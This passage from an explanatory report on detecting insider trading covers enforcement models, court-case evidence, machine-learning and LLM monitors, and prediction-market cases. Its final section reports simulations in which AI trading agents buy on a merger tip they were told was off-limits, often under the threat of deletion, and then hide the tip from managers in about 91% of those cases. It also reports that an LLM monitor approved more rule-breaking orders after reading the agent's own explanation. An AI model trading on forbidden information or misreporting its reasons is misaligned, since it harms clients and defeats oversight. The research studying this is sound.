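| 5% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 71% |

With the Patel and Putniņš estimate for mergers, most flags would be correct. A stricter threshold would also raise the share of correct flags, but it would miss more real cases. If it cut the false positive rate to 1% and sensitivity to 30%, the regulator in the 5% example would have 49 flags, 30 of them correct, and would miss 70 real cases instead of 50.

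The base rate also helps explain why FINRA waits for news. On most days, no one is trading on inside information in most stocks. A regulator that ran the same test every day on 4,000 stocks would produce about 50,000 false positives a year. Reviewing only the trading that preceded significant news excludes most of the days without insider trading, but the regulator can then act only after the insider has traded.

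Starting from news also focuses attention on the company in the news. Matthew Panuwat knew that another company was about to acquire his employer, and he made more than $100,000 by buying options in a third company that stood to gain when the deal became public. FINRA's managers call this shadow trading, and a court has endorsed the SEC's argument that information like Panuwat's can be material to a related company. To look for shadow trading, a regulator also has to examine trading in competitors, suppliers and customers. Checking ten related companies for each of the 2,000 announcements would add about 1,000 false positives to the illustrative test.

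## How insiders trade when the risk of being caught changes, 1998 to 2024

Insiders who expect FINRA to review trading that precedes major news have a reason to trade less than the insider in Kyle's model, who cares only about profit. Economists have worked out how the threat of prosecution should change insiders' orders and used court cases to check whether it does.

### Investigating only the large moves

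In *The Optimal Enforcement of Insider Trading Regulations*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (1998) asked which enforcement policy would be best for investors. Enforcement helps investors because market makers who lose less to insiders can offer everyone better prices. But investigations cost money, which in the model comes from a tax on trading, so the regulator has to choose when to investigate.

The best policy is to investigate after large trading volumes, large price movements or both, and to impose the maximum penalty on insiders caught making large trades and none on those who made small ones. This gives insiders a reason to keep their trades small. If every trade carried the maximum penalty, an insider who was going to trade anyway might as well trade heavily.

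Carre, Collin-Dufresne and Gabriel (2021) point out in *Insider Trading with Penalties* that insiders in the model always trade little enough to escape punishment, so the regulator pays for investigations but never collects a fine. Real regulators do collect fines, so some insiders must misjudge the risk or decide that it is worth taking.

Carre and colleagues reached a different policy by assuming that the regulator also wants prices to reflect information. Their efficient penalties stop small insider trades instead of large ones. The penalty for large trades is a fixed amount, so an insider with very valuable information accepts it and trades as much as if there were no law, while insiders with less valuable information don't trade.

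### What restraint costs an insider

A penalty that rises with the size of the trade works differently. In the earlier example of Kyle's model, the share price is $50, the insider knows the share is worth $60, and λ is $0.00025 per share. Suppose the insider also expects a penalty of kx² for an order of x shares, where k combines the chance of getting caught with the severity of the punishment. The expected net profit is:

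(v − p₀)x − λx² − kx²

This is largest when:

x = (v − p₀) / (2(λ + k))

If market makers keep the same pricing rule, the results are:

| Penalty coefficient k | Insider's order | Expected price | Gross profit | Expected penalty | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 shares | $55.00 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| λ / 4 | 16,000 shares | $54.00 | $96,000 | $16,000 | $80,000 |
| λ | 10,000 shares | $52.50 | $75,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
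| 3λ | 5,000 shares | $51.25 | $43,750 | $18,750 | $25,000 |

When k equals λ, the insider halves the order but loses only a quarter of the gross profit. Cutting the order by a fifth loses only 4%. Small cuts lose little because each of the last shares in the original order raised the price of all the others and so added almost nothing to the profit.

Trading fewer shares has a much larger effect on detection. Suppose a regulator flags any price rise above $3.20 because noise traders alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. The regulator would catch 76% of orders for 20,000 shares but only 39% of orders for 10,000.

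The pricing rule would soon change, because market makers who realized that insiders were holding back would treat each order as less informative and move the price less. Solving Kyle's two equations again with the same penalty gives a λ of about $0.00021. The insider then buys about 10,900 shares and makes a gross profit of about $84,000, recovering part of the profit lost to the penalty. The expected price rise is $2.28, compared with $5 without the penalty.

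Economists often assume a penalty of this shape because it keeps Kyle's model simple. Carre and colleagues proved that, in their version of the model, it is the least efficient shape a regulator could choose. Such a penalty also never deters anyone completely, because on a very small trade it is negligible compared with the profit. A fixed penalty, such as losing a career, is needed to explain why some people don't trade at all.

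Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Wealth or Stealth?*, assume that each investigation is harder when there are more noise traders, an effect that Kyle's model leaves out. In their model, the insider trades more than an average noise trader but much less than all the noise traders combined. As the number of noise traders grows, the insider's effect on the price shrinks toward zero.

In the example above, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of getting caught, because only their product matters. Qiao and Xia (2026) found in *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* that the two are no longer equivalent if investigators can act while the insider is still trading. Higher penalties then don't make up for weaker investigation. Insiders can also trade more intensely shortly before the announcement, when investigators have little time left to step in.

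### Random trades under disclosure

Company officers, directors and large shareholders have to report trades in their company's shares to the SEC, which makes the reports public. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds this requirement to Kyle's model with several rounds of trading by having the insider disclose each order after the round ends.

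If the insider followed a fixed rule, such as buying 2,000 shares for each dollar of underpricing, anyone could work out the share's value from the first report. But if everyone trusted the reports that much, the insider could profit by placing a misleading order. No rule that others can reverse in this way can therefore be an equilibrium. The insider's solution is to add a random number of shares, z, to the first order. With two rounds, the first order is:

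x₁ = β₁(v − p₀) + z, where β₁ = σᵤ / (√2 × σᵥ)

The standard deviation of z is σᵤ / √2. With the numbers from Kyle's example, an insider who knows the share is worth $60 buys about 14,100 shares, plus or minus a random amount with a standard deviation of about 7,100. About one time in 44, the random part is so negative that the insider sells. Averaged over all possible values of the share, the first order goes in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The last order has no random part, because the insider has no later profits to protect.

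Regulators use account-based tests to look for people who traded in the direction that the news made profitable, so random trades would weaken these tests. But Huddart and colleagues found that insiders who add random trades earn less than insiders in Kyle's model, and that prices absorb the information faster. Their model applies only loosely to illegal insiders, who don't publish their trades and who have to worry about prosecutors as well as market makers.

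### How prosecuted insiders spread their trades

The most detailed evidence on how illegal insiders respond to legal risk is Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2024. It covers more than 6,500 trades in 975 companies, from 530 SEC investigations. A working paper, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's *Becker Meets Kyle* (2019), describes 5,058 of the trades, in 840 companies, in more detail. Its main timings are:

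| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Information horizon | 28 days | 13 days |
| Delay between the tip and the first trade | 8 days | 2 days |
| Time between the first and last trades | 19 days | 8 days |

The price changed by a median of 32% between the tip and the news.

About one insider in five traded on only one day. Among the rest, the median insider's trades spanned 71% of the information horizon, with roughly equal amounts traded in the first and second halves of the trading period. The span makes insiders look more patient than they were, because it counts only the time between the first and last trades, and the median insider in the published sample made only two trades. Someone who bought on the first day and again just before the news would have a span close to 100%.

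Kacperczyk and Pagnotta also built a version of Kyle's model with two rounds of trading and a penalty that rises with the square of the total amount traded. When the expected penalty rises, the insider trades less overall and does a larger share of the trading in the first round. Without a penalty, the insider would trade more heavily in the second round. The risk that the news comes out early also encourages early trading, but it increases the total amount the insider trades.

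### Dodd-Frank, Newman and Bharara

To test these predictions, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta looked for events that changed legal risk without directly changing the market.

The first was the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which strengthened the SEC and created its whistleblower program. The working paper compared trades from 2011 to 2013 with trades from 2008 to 2010. Insiders traded earlier after the act, but they didn't spread their trades over more of the available time. They also traded smaller amounts, though this change was not statistically significant. The tips they acted on were more valuable, with the average price change between the tip and the news rising from 35% to 48.5%. This is consistent with people no longer taking the risk for small gains. However, the earlier period included the financial crisis, so the comparison may also reflect changes in the market.

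The second event lowered legal risk. On December 10, 2014, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont reversed the convictions of two hedge fund managers, Todd Newman and Anthony Chiasson, who had received tips through a chain of other people. The decision, which Kopel (2015) called a "bombshell ruling" in *Time to Define Insider Trading*, made prosecution much harder when the original tipper had received nothing valuable in return, and prosecutors dropped several other cases.

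In the working paper, insiders traded later and in larger amounts relative to normal volume after the ruling. But Kacperczyk and Pagnotta counted all of 2014 as "after", although the court didn't rule until December. The published article has a better design, which separates insiders who got their information directly, whom the ruling hardly affected, from those who got it through social connections. The second group traded later and increased its dollar volume by 30.8% of a standard deviation.

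The third test concerns Preet Bharara, who became the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan in 2009 and was known for pursuing insider trading. The working paper compared insiders in his district with those elsewhere, which helps separate his effect from that of nationwide changes such as Dodd-Frank. From 2009 to 2013, the amounts Manhattan insiders traded fell by 43% of a standard deviation. The published article also found smaller trades and more valuable tips in the district, but no statistically significant change in timing.

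All three tests use only insiders whom the SEC pursued, and tougher enforcement can change who gets caught. If Bharara's office had started bringing smaller cases, the average trade in its cases would have fallen even without insiders becoming more cautious. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that selection instead makes the measured response smaller than the true one, because regulators who screen for unusual volume mostly catch people who ignore legal risk. They also found a response among the insiders who should be the least cautious, those whose cases came from exchanges, brokers and FINRA. Their argument is plausible for screening by volume, but it doesn't rule out a change in which cases prosecutors chose.

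Evidence from a sample not limited to prosecuted investors supports the same conclusion. *Capital-Market Effects of Tipper-Tippee Insider Trading Law* examined the reported holdings of hedge funds in the area the Newman ruling covered. The funds became much better at picking local companies' shares after the ruling, and worse again after its reversal. Their stock picking did not improve where the legal risk had stayed the same. This doesn't prove that any fund used illegal tips, but a change in a court's definition of tipping shouldn't affect ordinary research skill.

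### Options after the Rajaratnam arrest

On October 16, 2009, federal agents arrested Raj Rajaratnam, head of the hedge fund Galleon, in what Bharara called the largest insider trading case in history. Bondarenko and Muravyev used the arrest to find out how much of the information in option trades came from insiders. Quantpedia's *How Common is Insider Trading?* reproduces their main results.

For each company in the S&P 500, the study divided purchases of put options, which pay off when a share falls, by purchases of call options. It counted only purchases that opened new positions on two large exchanges between May 2005 and May 2017. It then sorted the companies into ten groups by this put-call ratio and compared the groups' returns over the following week.

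Before the arrest, shares with the highest ratios underperformed those with the lowest by 0.24% a week, or about 12% a year. The pattern held in every calendar year, including the financial crisis. It disappeared soon after the arrest. The weekly difference was then −0.04% using one exchange's data and −0.01% using the other's.

Bondarenko and Muravyev concluded that most of the informed trading in these options had been based on inside information, because the arrest gave insiders a reason to stop trading but not investors who relied on legal research. Purchases of new options also peaked around the arrest and then declined, while share trading fell only slightly, so few insiders seem to have switched to shares. Before the arrest, the ratio had predicted returns better in weeks with unscheduled company news, when inside information is most useful, but that advantage also disappeared afterward.

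The change was sudden, which is good evidence for their explanation, but a single date can't rule out other causes. Markets were recovering from the financial crisis, and economists had published the put-call signal in 2006, so other traders could have weakened it by trading on it. The UK's takeover statistic also fell in the last quarter of 2009. News of the arrest may have frightened insiders in London, but both changes could also have had a cause unrelated to enforcement. Insiders didn't give up options altogether, as Jami's purchases in 2025 show.

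### Fewer insiders or quieter ones

Enforcement appears to change how much insider trading occurs and how visible it is. After legal risk rose, the tips insiders traded on were more valuable, which suggests that they passed up less valuable ones. Those who still traded generally used smaller orders. According to the published article, prices reflected no more than 40% of the inside information by the end of the trading period, and less when legal risk was high.

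Ma and colleagues cite a comparison over a longer period, in which insiders in SEC cases from 2003 to 2011 moved prices significantly less than those in Meulbroek's sample from the 1980s. Ma and colleagues attribute this to insiders' caution, though shares had also become easier to trade.

A regulator that relies on prices can't easily tell whether enforcement has made insiders trade before fewer takeovers or just buy fewer shares. Suppose insiders trade before 20% of takeovers, as Patel and Putniņš estimate, and the regulator uses the price test from the penalty example. If each insider buys 20,000 shares, the test flags 23% of takeovers, including false positives. If enforcement makes every insider halve the order, the test flags 16%, even though insider trading is as common as before and each insider still makes three quarters of the original gross profit. The test would also flag 16%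 if insiders kept buying 20,000 shares but traded before only 9% of takeovers, which would mean that more than half of the insider trading had stopped. The arithmetic is the same whether a person or a learning agent chooses the order.

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta warn in the working paper that better surveillance could therefore make the remaining insiders harder to detect. They see this as a reason to pay whistleblowers, since a tip from a colleague doesn't depend on how the insider traded.

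## Machine-learning detectors and prediction markets, 2019 to 2026

Supervised detectors learn from labeled examples, whereas Kyle's lambda, PIN and their relatives start from a theory of how informed traders behave. Researchers label past trades or trading days as informed or not, and a program searches for combinations of stock or trade measurements that separate the two groups. The researchers then test the program on labeled examples that they held back. Such a detector can pick up patterns that no theory predicts, but it also learns any mistakes in the labels.

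### Informed Trading Intensity

Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024), in *Informed Trading Intensity*, trained a model on trades by investors who turned out to be informed. Their main labels come from Schedule 13D filings, which Collin-Dufresne and Fos also used as their record of activist investors' purchases. The model's output, informed trading intensity (ITI), is a daily score for each stock. The data cover January 1993 to July 2019.

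ITI has five versions, each with its own training examples. *The Value of Information* (2026) lists them, and *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) explains how the three based on activists differ:

| Version | Training examples |
|---|---|
| 13D | Activists, over the full 60 days that the form covers |
| Patient | Activists, first 40 days |
| Impatient | Activists, last 20 days |
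| Insider | Corporate insiders |
| Short | Short sellers, who profit if a share falls |

The patient and impatient versions reflect the difference Ahern found between insiders with weeks to trade and those with days. Activists buy more aggressively in the last 20 days, so the impatient version more closely matches a hurried insider. The match is imperfect because activists partly control when the news comes out.

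*The Value of Information* checks the ITI scores against a separate estimate of how much private information about a stock is worth at different times. It finds that ITI is higher when the information is worth more. Informed traders should be more active at those times, so the result supports the measure. The result doesn't show how many informed trades ITI misses or how many days without informed trading get a high score.

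The labels also limit what ITI can detect. Activists, most short sellers and most corporate insiders who report their trades act legally, so a high score is a sign of informed trading, whether or not it is lawful. Days without a disclosed trade may still include informed trading, and the model then learns to treat the effect of that trading on the market as normal.

### Boosted trees and the 99% result

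In *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach*, Neupane and Griva (2025) tried to separate unlawful trades from lawful ones. They used Form 4 filings, the trade reports that company officers, directors and large shareholders send to the SEC. Each trade had 110 measurements covering the company's finances, the share's past returns and risk, and the trader's role.

Their detector consists of decision trees. A tree sorts trades by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the trader is a director. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left, and the prediction is the sum of all of them:

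ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x holds the measurements for one trade, fₖ is the output of tree k, and K was usually a little over 500. Neupane and Griva used 1,992 trades labeled unlawful and 1,992 labeled lawful. They trained on 80% of the trades and reached 99% accuracy on the rest. In 2019, Deng and colleagues had reached 85% accuracy on Chinese insider trading cases with the same technique.

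That figure depends heavily on how the researchers built the data. *Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading* (Neupane, Griva and colleagues, 2025) labeled trades as unlawful by comparing names on Form 4 filings with names of defendants in SEC complaints, accepting any pair that scored above 85% for similar spelling. "John A. Smith" would match "John R. Smith". Even a correct match shows only that the SEC sued the person, who may also have reported many lawful trades.

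A bigger problem is that most of the lawful examples probably came from different companies and years than the unlawful ones, because Neupane and Griva drew them at random from 9.6 million trades. After they removed overlapping measurements, the most useful measurements included the share's sensitivity to the market, its return, its price relative to operating earnings, and whether the trader was a director. These describe the company and the trader more than how the trade was placed. A model could do well by learning which companies the SEC had investigated, especially if trades by one defendant were in both the training and the test data.

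The results fit this suspicion but don't prove it. Accuracy rose from 89% with 320 trades to 99% with all 3,984, where repeated trades by the same people would be more common. However, a detector that had learned real signs of insider trading would also improve with more data. A harder test would compare each unlawful trade with lawful trades in the same company's shares in the same weeks, and would use companies absent from the training data.

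Half of the trades in the test were unlawful, a far higher share than in a real market. Neupane and Griva count lawful trades as the "positive" class, so their false negatives are lawful trades flagged as unlawful. The later paper reprints the results with the two error rates swapped, but both are close to 1%. At that rate, running the detector on the full 9.6 million trades would flag about 96,000 lawful trades and nearly all of the 1,992 labeled unlawful, so only about 2% of the flags would be correct.

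The detector also cannot find many of the people the SEC pursues, such as Jami, who had no Form 4 to file because he held no position at Semrush.

Neupane and colleagues added a causal forest, a method for estimating what would change if one feature of a case were different. For each trade it estimates:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

For director status, Y(1) is the outcome when a director makes the trade and Y(0) is the outcome if someone else had made it. Nobody can observe both, so the forest compares trades that are otherwise alike. The effects were statistically significant for director status, return, market sensitivity and share price relative to book value.

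These effects are hard to interpret because the outcome label depends on an SEC complaint. If the SEC is more likely to catch directors, or to sue them, the forest would show an effect of being a director even if directors broke the law no more often than anyone else. The forest also doesn't improve detection, since the boosted trees do all the classifying.

### Looking for insiders who trade together

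In *Needles in a haystack*, Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025) used no labels. They searched 2.9 million trades that US company insiders had reported between 2014 and 2024 for people at the same company who repeatedly traded at the same times. They expected such people to be sharing information or acting on the same secret.

For each trade by one insider, the method finds the other insider's closest trade in time and gives the pair of trades a weight:

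w(d) = 1 − d/7, or zero if the trades are more than seven days apart

Here d is the gap in days. The method averages the weights in both directions, separately for purchases and sales, then combines the results into one score. Two insiders who always bought one day apart would score 0.86, or 0.71 if they always bought two days apart. The researchers linked a pair if the score was above 0.8, both people had traded at least eight times, and their trades had overlapped in at least four weeks.

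This produced a network of 4,650 insiders and 7,007 links. Company rules often restrict insiders to trading in certain weeks, so some overlap is inevitable. Jaeger and colleagues measured how much by repeating the analysis on two kinds of artificial data, 1,000 times each:

| Data | Insiders with a link | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trades | 4,650 | 7,007 |
| Trades spread at random over permitted days | 22 | 19 |
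| Real dates, with traders' names shuffled within each company and period | 780 | 1,450 |

The second comparison is stricter because it keeps every burst of trading that followed company news, yet the real data still contain almost five times as many links. Some insiders therefore trade together more than chance and shared news would explain.

Shuffling the names removes every kind of coordination, so the comparison can't separate illegal coordination from legal coordination. In one cluster of 41 insiders, for example, 36 belonged to the same family. Relatives who own a company together might sell on the same days because they share inside information, but they might also share a financial adviser or be settling an estate.

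Without labels, Jaeger and colleagues couldn't calculate sensitivity or a false positive rate, so they checked the 100 most central insiders and the 100 with the most unusual connections against records of past cases. Three of the most central had sat on the board of AVEO Pharmaceuticals, but the authorities had charged other executives there. The insider with the most unusual connections was the chief executive of Plug Power. Jaeger and colleagues write that he "has been prosecuted for insider trading", but the case they describe is a civil class action over share sales before an accounting restatement. A few such matches among 200 names are weak evidence, since the paper gives no comparison figure for 200 randomly chosen executives.

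The method also works only when people trade together repeatedly under their own names. It would miss someone who traded once on a tip, and anyone outside the company.

### LLM monitors compared with a simple detector

A large language model needs no labeled trades, so a firm or regulator could show it trading records and ask what looks suspicious. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, tested four models this way on market manipulation, such as placing large orders and canceling them to mislead other traders. They did not test insider trading. The models reviewed 900 artificial records, half of them manipulative, and saw each one with up to four neighboring records on either side.

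Luo and colleagues scored the monitors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

They compared the models with hand-written rules and with logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method, which they trained on 900 other labeled records.

| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Sensitivity |
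|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.4% | 61.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude Fable | 70.0% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 59.5% | 91.7% |
| Hand-written rules | 70.0% | 79.7% | 72.2% |
| Logistic regression | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Because half of the records were manipulative, a monitor that flagged every record would have scored 66.7%. Two of the four language models scored lower, and the other two scored only slightly higher. All four had a precision above 50%, so they did better than guessing, but about 40% of Kimi K3's flags were wrong even though the unusually high share of manipulative records made false flags less likely.

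Logistic regression had one advantage in this comparison because it had learned from 900 examples made by the same generator, while the language models had only verbal descriptions of each kind of manipulation. A regulator with few confirmed cases would be closer to the language models' position. The language models scored 8 to 18 percentage points higher in an easier version where account names hinted at each trader's role, but real account codes don't contain such hints.

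Luo and colleagues also had the models review 256 orders from an AI trading agent, half of which the simulation had rejected for breaking its limits. Claude Fable wrongly approved 6% of the rejected orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, and 15% when it could also read the agent's explanation. Telling it to check each rule explicitly reduced this to under 2%. The explanation had no clear effect on the other three models, so this may be a weakness of one model. The result is still a reason to judge orders before reading the trader's explanation.

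### Betting on secrets

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 17 cents implies a probability of about 17%. Polymarket, one of the two largest platforms, records trades on a public blockchain. Anyone can see what each account (or "wallet") bought and when, but not who owns the account. Researchers therefore have account-level data for a whole market, which they rarely get for shares.

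On February 28, 2026, the US and Israel attacked Iran. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, report that six newly created wallets made about $1.2 million on a contract that paid out if the US struck Iran by that date. One of them first traded 71 minutes before the news, when the contract's price implied a 17% chance of a strike, and made about $553,000.

In the best-documented case, prosecutors on April 23, 2026 charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army Special Forces master sergeant, with trading on classified information about the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke allegedly made $409,881 from 13 trades in the week before the operation. In *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, Nechepurenko (2026) calls this the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Mitts said in Columbia Law School's *Professor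 Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that Van Dyke was easy to trace because he used a personal email address.

Prosecutors have also indicted a Google engineer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) puts his profit from confidential search data at more than $1 million. The same article mentions a French investigation into whether someone heated an airport temperature sensor with a hair dryer and then won money on weather contracts. A screen for well-timed bets would flag those bets too, although the bettor would have caused the result rather than learned it early.

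The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, is the main regulator of these markets. In February 2026 it issued an advisory confirming that it could police fraud in them, and it announced modest fines against a political candidate and a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. It brought its own case over the Maduro bets in April. Mitts and Ofir consider the law unsettled, because most of these contracts probably aren't securities and the CFTC's fraud rule is in some ways narrower than the SEC's.

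### A screen with 210,718 flags

Mitts and Ofir screened Polymarket's trading from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet and a market on five signals:

- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets;
- its size compared with the same wallet's other bets;
- its profit;
- how close it came to the event;
- how far the wallet bet in one direction only.

The screen flagged 210,718 combinations. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance, and made about $143 million in what Mitts and Ofir call anomalous profit.

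The win rate is weaker evidence of insider trading than it looks, because profit is one of the screen's five signals. Flagged bets would win unusually often even if nobody had inside information. A fair comparison with chance has to select the simulated bets for profit in the same way.

The averages also don't look much like insider trading. The nearly 50,000 wallets in the data averaged more than four flags each, and few people have advance knowledge of four separate events. Profit averaged about $680 per flag. A group made up mostly of professional or unusually keen bettors, with a few real insiders, could easily produce these averages.

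The $143 million estimate could be too low or too high. Mitts and Ofir call it "almost certainly a lower bound" because the screen leaves out positions below $500 and can't catch people who deliberately bet small. That would be right if every flag were correct, but innocent flags inflate the estimate. Mitts himself describes the method as "just a statistical screen", and he counts sophisticated election models as non-public information. A trader known as Theo made more than $80 million on the 2024 US election with bets that were large and profitable, as an insider's would be, but Cornerstone Research's *Regulation of Trading in Prediction Markets* treats the research on polls behind them as legitimate.

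### Skill, luck and accounts that vanish

Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026) used a different test, which Nechepurenko describes in detail. They simulated 10,000 trading histories for each of Polymarket's 1.72 million accounts by randomly switching the direction of the account's bets on each event, while keeping the events, prices, sizes and times of its trades the same. They classed an account as skilled if its actual profit exceeded 95% of the simulated profits. About 3.1% of accounts qualified.

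A test at the 5% level can label up to one account in 20 as skilled by luck, so the 3.1% figure is weak evidence of skill by itself. Persistence is much better evidence. In a random split of the events, 44% of accounts that looked skilled in one part also looked skilled in the other, far more than luck would produce. According to a summary in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, this small group is responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer.

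People can be skilled at betting for many innocent reasons. Sports and cryptocurrency make up 79% of Polymarket's markets, and someone who reads injury news faster than others will pass the test as easily as someone with military secrets.

The test also can't detect an insider who bets once. With a single event, random switching picks the winning side half the time, so no profit, however large, can beat 95% of the simulations. An account needs at least five events, all called correctly, to reach that threshold, because the chance of calling five correctly at random is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The test classified three suspicious accounts that had bet on Maduro's removal as "lucky winners".

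Gómez-Cram and colleagues wrote a separate rule to find such people. It flags an account that opened in the week before an event, traded at least $1,000, all of it on that event, made at least $1,000, and never traded after the event was settled. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758.

The profit on one of the three Maduro accounts matched the figure in Van Dyke's indictment to the dollar. This is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test, because the researchers developed the rule with the Maduro accounts in mind. They also found that the flagged accounts' bets predicted final outcomes, but this was almost guaranteed because the rule accepts only accounts that made money.

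Nobody has published the share of the 1,950 accounts that belonged to insiders. Nechepurenko, who works at a private firm and promotes a measure of his own, lists several innocent groups that fit the rule:

- newcomers who join for one big news event, win and leave;
- people who open accounts to collect promotional rewards;
- bots that someone built for a single event;
- regular traders who use a new account for each event to protect their privacy;
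- people who acted quickly on public news.

Knowing which markets attract suspicious bets helps to separate insiders from these groups. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* examined every settled market and found the clearest signs of leaks in those about military or defense actions. Newcomers and reward seekers have no obvious reason to do better on these markets than on football, but people who plan military operations can bet on what they know. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date.

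### How much the price gave away

Nechepurenko's own measure, the information leakage score, ignores accounts and looks only at the price, much as an event study does. *ForesightFlow* (2026) sets out the framework. The score is the share of the total price move that came before the news:

Score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

Suppose a contract opens at 12 cents, reaches 17 cents just before the news and pays $1. The score is 5/88, or about 6%, which would be read as a sign that almost nothing had leaked, even though someone who bought at those prices would have received six to eight times their money. As with shares, insiders who buy without moving the price barely raise the score.

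The score also depends on knowing exactly when the news came out. For a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026, Nechepurenko got a score of 0.11 using the time of the first news reports. Using a point an hour before the contract's formal settlement gave −0.33, which would mean the price had been moving the wrong way. He tried to calculate the score for 18 markets on the Iran conflict, and only that one had all the required data.

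## AI agents start to trade, and some act on inside information, 2023 to 2026

All the insiders in the court cases so far were people. When Manabat's note appeared, no AI system was known to have traded on inside information of its own accord in the real world. But AI agents now trade with real money, and in simulations they have often bought shares on a tip.

### How far agents trade real money

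The US brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced on May 27 that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account. The agent can use only the money in that account, but it can place orders without the customer approving each one. At launch it could trade only shares, and Robinhood planned to add options, futures and event contracts. On September 29, Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and announced built-in agents that trade around the clock. The figure doesn't measure how much the agents trade.

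In a public contest called Alpha Arena, six leading language models also traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money, and most lost some of it over a short season, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents.

Professional trading desks have used rule-based algorithms for years, but agents that make their own decisions seem to be rarer there. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported that traders expect to stay in work for a while because agents might go rogue and human relationships matter in trading. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but claims that banks have already adopted agents are not much more reliable. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about such claims because there is no clear way to define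 adoption or measure what it earns.

On June 23, seven House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about the new retail services (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had required safeguards such as order-size limits and transaction logs, and what liability AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors. They also asked about agents that act on manipulated information or social media rumors, but not about agents that act on inside information.

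### A merger tip in a simulation

In 2023, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio under pressure to improve its results. They then gave it a tip about a merger and told it that trading on the tip was against the rules. As Manabat recounts, the model sometimes bought the shares anyway, usually after acknowledging in its reasoning that this was illegal, and then misled its managers about why. In some runs it repeated the false account when the managers asked directly.

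In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reused this scenario to compare single agents with teams. In every run, public research recommended holding a stock, while an internal source revealed that a merger was imminent. The agent decided whether to buy, reported to a manager, and then answered a direct question about whether it had known of the merger. In a team, one agent gathered information, another proposed a strategy, and a third decided and wrote the report.

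The researchers tested seven open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their four sets of instructions ranged from acting lawfully to maximizing the objective even if that took deception. They also created five kinds of pressure. In two of these, the agent had already refused to use the tip before the final decision. They ran each combination 100 times with single agents and 100 times with teams, for 14,000 runs of each.

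| Pressure | Single agents that bought | Teams that bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of layoffs, closure and deletion of the agent | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| Detection likely | 22.1% | 61.5% |
| Detection unlikely | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| Earlier refusal on ethical and legal grounds | 33.1% | 59.7% |
| Earlier refusal for fear of punishment | 35.0% | 57.0% |
| All runs | 35.4% | 68.2% |

Single agents responded to the risk of getting caught, as human insiders seem to. They bought about half as often when their instructions described detection as likely rather than unlikely, while teams of agents hardly responded to the difference.

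Onyame and colleagues attribute the higher rate in teams to coordination, but the agents' job descriptions may explain part of it. The first agent's job was to pass on relevant public and private signals, which could make news of a secret merger look like an ordinary input. A single agent with the same job description would have made a fairer comparison.

Single agents and teams alike hid or misrepresented the role of the tip in their reports after about 91% of the purchases. Nearly all the agents that did this kept up the false account when the manager asked about it.

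Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged every run. One person then checked 700 of the runs without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with every verdict, so the judge's error rate on purchases is probably below 0.5%. This makes the rates in the table more credible, but the check covered only runs from before the researchers tried to remove the behavior through training.

### Training agents to be honest

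The training method, called PACT, has two stages. Each model first learns from 10,000 examples of honest answers, none of them about insider trading. It then writes its own answers to further prompts, and the training pulls its choice of words toward that of a small model from the same family that the researchers have already trained to be honest. At each word, the training penalizes the difference between the two models:

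Penalty = sum over all possible next words of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a word, and q is the probability that the honest model gives to it. The penalty is zero if the two models agree and large if the model in training gives high probability to words that the honest model would rarely use.

The first stage alone cut purchases from 35% to 24% of runs for single agents and from 68% to 37% for teams. The next table shows the effect of both stages under the most severe pressure, the threat of closure and deletion:

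| Instructions | Single agents, before | Single agents, after | Teams, before | Teams, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act lawfully | 10% | 2% | 91% | 6% |
| Neutral | 32% | 13% | 97% | 55% |
| Maximize profit | 46% | 27% | 98% | 62% |
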